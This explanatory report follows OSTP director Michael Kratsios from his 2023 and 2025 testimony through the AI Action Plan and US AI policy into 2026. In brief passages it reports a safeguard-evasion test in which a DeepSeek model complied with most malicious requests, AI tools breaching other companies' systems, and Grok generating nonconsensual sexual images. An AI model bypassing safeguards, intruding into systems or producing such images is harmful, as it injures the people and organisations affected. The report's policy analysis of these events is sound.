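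Markey also asked twice about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles that OSTP published in 2022. Kratsios said he looked forward to learning more about the office's previous work on AI, though he had already cited the Blueprint in his House testimony as an example of how the Biden administration had continued work on AI.

### What he had told the House in 2023

Kratsios gave that testimony on October 18, 2023, while he was at Scale AI and 12 days before Biden signed his AI order. He called developing "safe, secure, and responsible" AI a critical topic. Besides the Blueprint, he mentioned the voluntary safety commitments the Biden administration had obtained from AI companies. He also said the administration had recognized the value of red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. That August, more than 2,000 people had red-teamed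 eight leading language models at an event the administration supported.

His main complaint was that agencies had not finished the AI work already required of them. He cited a Stanford study that found agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements in an AI law and two of Trump's orders. He wanted them to finish before anyone added more. He also endorsed guidance from the first Trump administration that told agencies to decide which risks are acceptable, partly by comparing expected costs with expected benefits. This partly settles who should set the acceptable level of risk in a case like the cyberattack test, but agencies can apply the guidance only where they have authority to regulate.

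On general-purpose models, he had said the Energy Department, with its supercomputers and national laboratories, could be a "natural home" for the government's work on assessing "frontier risk," the dangers of the most advanced systems. He did not repeat the idea in 2025. When Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether the laboratories should use AI to assess national security risks, Kratsios said they already did and should continue, but he did not discuss the risks of AI itself.

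The circumstances of the earlier hearing make the contrast with 2025 less striking. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), the official outline of that hearing, describes its purpose as examining methods and tools for managing AI risks, so he was bound to talk about them. He also had a commercial reason to praise testing, because Scale built the platform for the August event and, he told the House, fine-tuned, red-teamed or tested nearly all the leading language models. Most of his policy was the same in both years. He wanted rules by sector, stricter rules for riskier uses, and better methods of testing. By 2025, however, he had mostly stopped talking about safe AI and frontier risk.

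### Caution or avoidance?

As a nominee, Kratsios had good reasons to say little. The AI Action Plan and the review of Biden's AI policies were both unfinished. The AI Safety Institute belonged to the Commerce Department, so announcing a vision for it would have meant speaking for Lutnick. He also had little to gain from arguing with Cruz, or from attacking Biden in front of Democrats whose votes he might win. Senators were partly responsible too, because none of them asked him whether AI could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. His silence on those dangers is therefore weak evidence of his views.

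Caution explains his replies about the institute fairly well, but not those about bias, which he was willing to discuss with Blunt Rochester and not with Markey. It also doesn't easily explain his answer to Baldwin. When she asked what guardrails, if any, AI should have in health care, he spoke only about its benefits, from drug discovery to running hospitals. She had just 20 seconds left, which partly excuses the omission. But in 2023 he had himself given medical AI as an example of a use that needs strict testing, and he could have repeated that in one sentence without committing Trump to anything new. The most likely explanation is that he was avoiding topics that Republicans like Cruz associated with Biden, while keeping most of his older views on testing.

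His later testimony gives some support to both readings. *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025) contains a transcript of his return to the committee that September, after his confirmation. His opening statement was much blunter about conflicting state rules, warning of "Balkanized rulemaking that chokes product adoption," so he had probably been holding back with Moreno. He also said the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness." He did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities in that statement, even though he no longer had a nominee's reason to be careful.

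## How much of the testimony reappears in the AI Action Plan and in his record since?

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks before Kratsios returned to the committee to discuss it. Kratsios signed it with Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and also national security adviser. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mostly a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, grouped under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, put the number of actions at over 90. The text has 103 bullet points, with 58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. One of them, on national security evaluations, appears twice with identical wording.

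*Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the AI Action Plan contains only proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do. Later actions by Trump, Congress and the agencies are therefore better evidence of actual policy.

| Subject | Kratsios as nominee | AI Action Plan | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | NIST should develop measurement science | Same, plus testing of frontier models with their developers | Renamed the AI Safety Institute; finalized voluntary hacking tests in 2026 |
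| State laws | A patchwork of privacy laws is bad for everyone | Less AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules | Order against state AI laws (2025); proposal to Congress (2026) |
| Sandboxes | Written answer to Luján | Recommended | Cruz introduced a bill |
| Chip controls | Enforce them | Track chips; add controls on chipmaking parts | Trump allowed some advanced sales to China |
| AI exports | Make American AI the world's default | Sell allies full packages of chips, models and software | Started an export program |
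| Research money | Gave no figure | Many priorities, no budget | White House sought a 57 percent cut to NSF; Congress made a small one |
| Government AI uses | Pick out "high impact" uses by scale and benefit | Use the existing lists to share tools | Budget office defined "high-impact" by effects on rights and safety |

### Testing and the renamed institute

In February, Kratsios declined to offer a vision for the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it at NIST as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Seventeen of the plan's 103 recommendations name CAISI, compared with seven that name OSTP. CAISI's tasks include evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, looking for security flaws in Chinese models, and helping other agencies run their own tests.

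Kratsios's favorite answer from the hearing reappears almost intact in the AI Action Plan, under which NIST, the Energy Department and NSF are to lead work on "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models." The plan also leaves the same gap as his answer to Cantwell about testing standards. CAISI evaluates American models in partnership with their developers, but the plan does not require a company to submit a model or to hold one back if it does badly.

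The plan goes well beyond what Kratsios told senators about bias. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This largely turns Cruz's complaint into policy, though Kratsios had not endorsed it in February. CAISI is to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which is close to what Sheehy had proposed. Agencies are to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias." Enforcing this requires someone to decide what counts as an objective answer, the same problem that makes misinformation hard to measure.

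CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek in the fall of 2025. When its testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, versus 8 percent for the American models. This is the kind of measurement Kratsios had promised Rosen. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, the center also worked with both companies on security.

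The administration was meanwhile trying to shrink NIST. When Kratsios testified to a House subcommittee on January 14, 2026, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, said the administration's 2026 budget cut the agency by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory program. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026) gives the full exchange. Those cuts are hard to reconcile with the plan, which makes recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for agencies including NIST. Klobuchar and Schatz had asked for much the same thing in February 2025.

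### From a privacy patchwork to state AI laws

Kratsios had complained to Moreno about a patchwork of state privacy laws, without mentioning AI laws. The plan cautiously extends that concern to AI. Agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the rules would make it less effective. Under the same passage, the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. The caution may partly reflect the Senate's 99 to 1 vote three weeks earlier to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

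Trump went further with an order on December 11, 2025. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's AI policy page, lists it as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI." In the order, Trump directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them, and told Kratsios and Sacks to draft a recommendation for a federal law. Kratsios's role is therefore clearer here than in most of the plan.

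Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Kratsios in January that she thought the order was unconstitutional. She objected to blocking the states while Congress passed nothing itself, though she did not defend every state law and said California's governor had rightly vetoed some bills that went too far. Kratsios replied to such criticism that a patchwork of state laws favors "deep-pocketed" technology companies, which can afford to comply with many laws.

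He has a point about fixed costs. A startup may need nearly as many lawyers as Google to understand 50 sets of rules, and has far less revenue to pay them. But the argument is weak against a state law that applies only to the largest developers. It also doesn't rebut Lofgren, since a federal law would fix the patchwork too.

The White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026) describes a four-page framework that left the disputes over child protection and overriding state law unresolved. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had voted against the moratorium, still saw an improvement, saying in Nextgov/FCW's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026) that asking Congress to set a federal standard was "a very different thing" from just saying no to state laws. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield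 to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that by September Congress was still divided and inactive on AI regulation.

### Sandboxes and high-impact uses

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. Kratsios had answered a written question from Luján about sandboxes, and the plan recommends setting them up with help from agencies such as the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies and researchers could deploy AI tools quickly in a sandbox if they agreed to share their data and results.

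Cruz announced a bill to create such a program, the SANDBOX Act, at the September 2025 hearing. As he explained it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), a company would identify a federal rule that hinders it and ask for a waiver or modification. The government could grant one for two years, under a written agreement that made the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. Cruz said this was "not a free pass" because people using AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. Since a waiver would exempt a company from a rule that others must follow, he seems to have meant general law, such as negligence and consumer protection. The bill would put OSTP in charge of the program, giving Kratsios's office a kind of regulatory power it has never had.

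OSTP did carry out the plan's first recommendation. In September 2025 it asked businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back.

In April 2025, before the plan came out, OMB issued guidance on the government's own use of AI. The guidance adopted Kratsios's phrase "high impact" but gave it a different meaning. AI counts as high-impact there if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to housing, credit and government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards, and give people a way to appeal, though officials can grant waivers.

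This is much closer to the levels of risk Peters had suggested. Even a small fraud-detection system would probably count as high-impact if officials relied on it to stop benefits. The new guidance is also close to the Biden administration's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, although the plan describes it as a reduction in "onerous rules."

### Chips, exports and foreign governments

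Kratsios had told Schmitt that the US was not protecting its technology well if Chinese buyers still got restricted chips. On enforcement, the AI Action Plan recommends exploring features that verify a chip's location, working with intelligence officials to learn where smugglers divert chips, and controlling the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. It calls denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of national security, but it doesn't specify which chips China may buy.

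Trump decided separately which chips Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the export limits, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25 percent. The Commerce Department then replaced its presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review.

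Officials argued that selling China less than the best chips keeps its companies dependent on American technology. This serious argument resembles Kratsios's own hope of making American AI the world's default, but it is hard to reconcile with the plan. The location checks the plan proposes can stop smugglers but don't restrict chips that the government has allowed Nvidia to sell.

The plan is clearer about friendly countries. The Commerce Department is to collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, models, software and applications, and other agencies are to help sell them. Cantwell liked the idea, and at the September hearing she spoke of a "tech-NATO" that would spread American products and standards while keeping out bad actors. Kratsios said at the January hearing that technology ministers from around the world had expressed interest in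 joining, Scientific American reported. Their interest is encouraging, but it doesn't commit their countries to buying anything.

Kratsios became more critical of international bodies after the hearing. In February 2025 he was proud of having helped shape the OECD's AI principles. The AI Action Plan lists the OECD among organizations that have proposed AI frameworks and says that "too many of these efforts" favored burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct. The following January he told the House that the administration was pushing back against "global AI governance" at the United Nations and the G7.

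### Research money

The plan lists many research priorities, from automated laboratories to better scientific datasets, but includes no budget for them. The White House had already asked Congress to cut NSF from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion in 2026, nearly as large a cut as Cantwell had feared. Kratsios had told her in March that no request existed yet. Congress rejected the request and in January 2026 gave NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3 percent. The senators who asked Kratsios to speak up for NSF had good reason to worry, but what he advised inside the White House is not public.

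Baldwin said in September 2025 that the administration had also canceled more than $800 million in NSF grants and $8.9 billion at the National Institutes of Health. She told Kratsios that supportive words about American AI "mean nothing" if the government undercuts its researchers.

Kratsios has responded by emphasizing how the money is used, much as he did with Baldwin in February. In January he praised the Genesis Mission, which Trump had launched the previous November to combine federal datasets with supercomputers and help scientists design experiments, run simulations and make predictions. He called it the largest federal scientific effort since Apollo.

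Kratsios was still making a version of this case in October 2026, in a *New York Times* interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Donovan (2026) reports in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that Kratsios said science was slowing down and that the private sector should play a bigger role. Donovan considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. Even a real slowdown would not show that spending less would help, since a field where discoveries are getting harder may need more money to keep the same pace.

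Lofgren raised a different inconsistency. Kratsios had argued to Kim for leaving more funding decisions to the market. By January 2026, the government owned stakes in rare-earth mining companies and nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, a much bigger bet on a particular company than NSF makes when it funds a physics grant. Lofgren called this socialism and asked how it differed from Chinese state capitalism.

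### What senators had not heard about

The plan's largest addition on safety is a section on frontier models. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that these models could soon create new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Kratsios had discussed "frontier risk" in the House in 2023 but hardly at all as a nominee. They also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommended a Pentagon research program on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), control, and resistance to attack.

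LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed both sections in its commentary. The plan gives narrower reasons for the research than many AI safety researchers would. It presents unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Kratsios had made a similar argument to Hickenlooper about trust and adoption.

The plan's safety rule on synthetic DNA is stricter than anything Kratsios proposed in February. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The plan calls for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation," but no comparable requirement applies to AI developers.

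Lofgren complained in January that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI." Her criticism is unfair on weapons and cyberattacks, but mostly right about harm to ordinary users. For example, the plan's section on deepfakes is about fake evidence in court. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had generated sexual images of people without their consent. When Lofgren asked whether agencies were still paying for it, Kratsios said he was not personally involved in that procurement. He declined to say whether he had recently discussed the matter with Trump or the Justice Department.

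### Whose plan was it?

The plan probably includes some of the answers Kratsios held back in February, but its similarity to his testimony is weak evidence of that. He was one of three signatories, and Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an OSTP adviser, as the main staff drafter. Trump had also set the goal of dominance in the January 2025 AI order, before the hearing.

The White House also received more than 10,000 public comments. One, from the think tank IAPS (2025), urged the government to build trust in American AI and to focus on national security, basic research and standards. Kratsios or many others in Washington could have made the same recommendations. Measurement had been NIST's job for decades, so its inclusion in the plan is weak evidence of who put it there.

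More distinctive matches would be better evidence, but the plan's most distinctive passages sound more like senators than Kratsios. The changes to NIST's framework sound like Cruz, and the tests of Chinese models for propaganda sound like Sheehy, though they may not have been the source either. Kratsios's office did matter. At an event recorded in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, the think tank's head, John Hamre, said such a coherent framework would not have been possible without OSTP. Hamre may have been generous because he was introducing a guest, but his claim is plausible because OSTP's job is to coordinate agencies.

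### Testing and the slowdown debate in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security." By August 3, the administration had finalized voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. On August 4, the White House discussed the tests with AI companies, while Senate Democrats complained of unpredictable policy (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

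This is more than Kratsios promised as a nominee, but outsiders can't judge how good the tests are. In September the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." Keeping particular test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train on them, but hiding who runs the tests and what happens to the results is harder to justify.

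CAISI was in a weak position to reassure anyone. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, with no reason given (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). But NIST's measurement work continued. That month it introduced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Models cannot have memorized the answers if their developers have not seen the data.

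In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, with support from the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kratsios responded on Fox News on September 20 that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop on its own. He also said the government already had enough tools to deal with such problems. His remarks appear in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Business Insider story.

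Kratsios was right that nobody makes these companies build more powerful models, and their calls for regulation deserve some suspicion, since rules can also hold back competitors. But the executives wanted a coordinated slowdown. A company that stops alone may just hand its lead to a less careful rival, and the danger remains. Kratsios accepts this logic for countries. In the same interview, he favored talks with China on avoiding shared risks, which would make little sense if each side could protect itself by stopping alone.

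Kratsios's future influence is uncertain. In March, Axios called him the White House's point person for turning Trump's AI orders into policy, but The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* credits that role to Susie Wiles, who ran AI policy for eight months as chief of staff. In October, Trump named four officials, not including Kratsios, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of the four, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Kratsios was still OSTP director in November.
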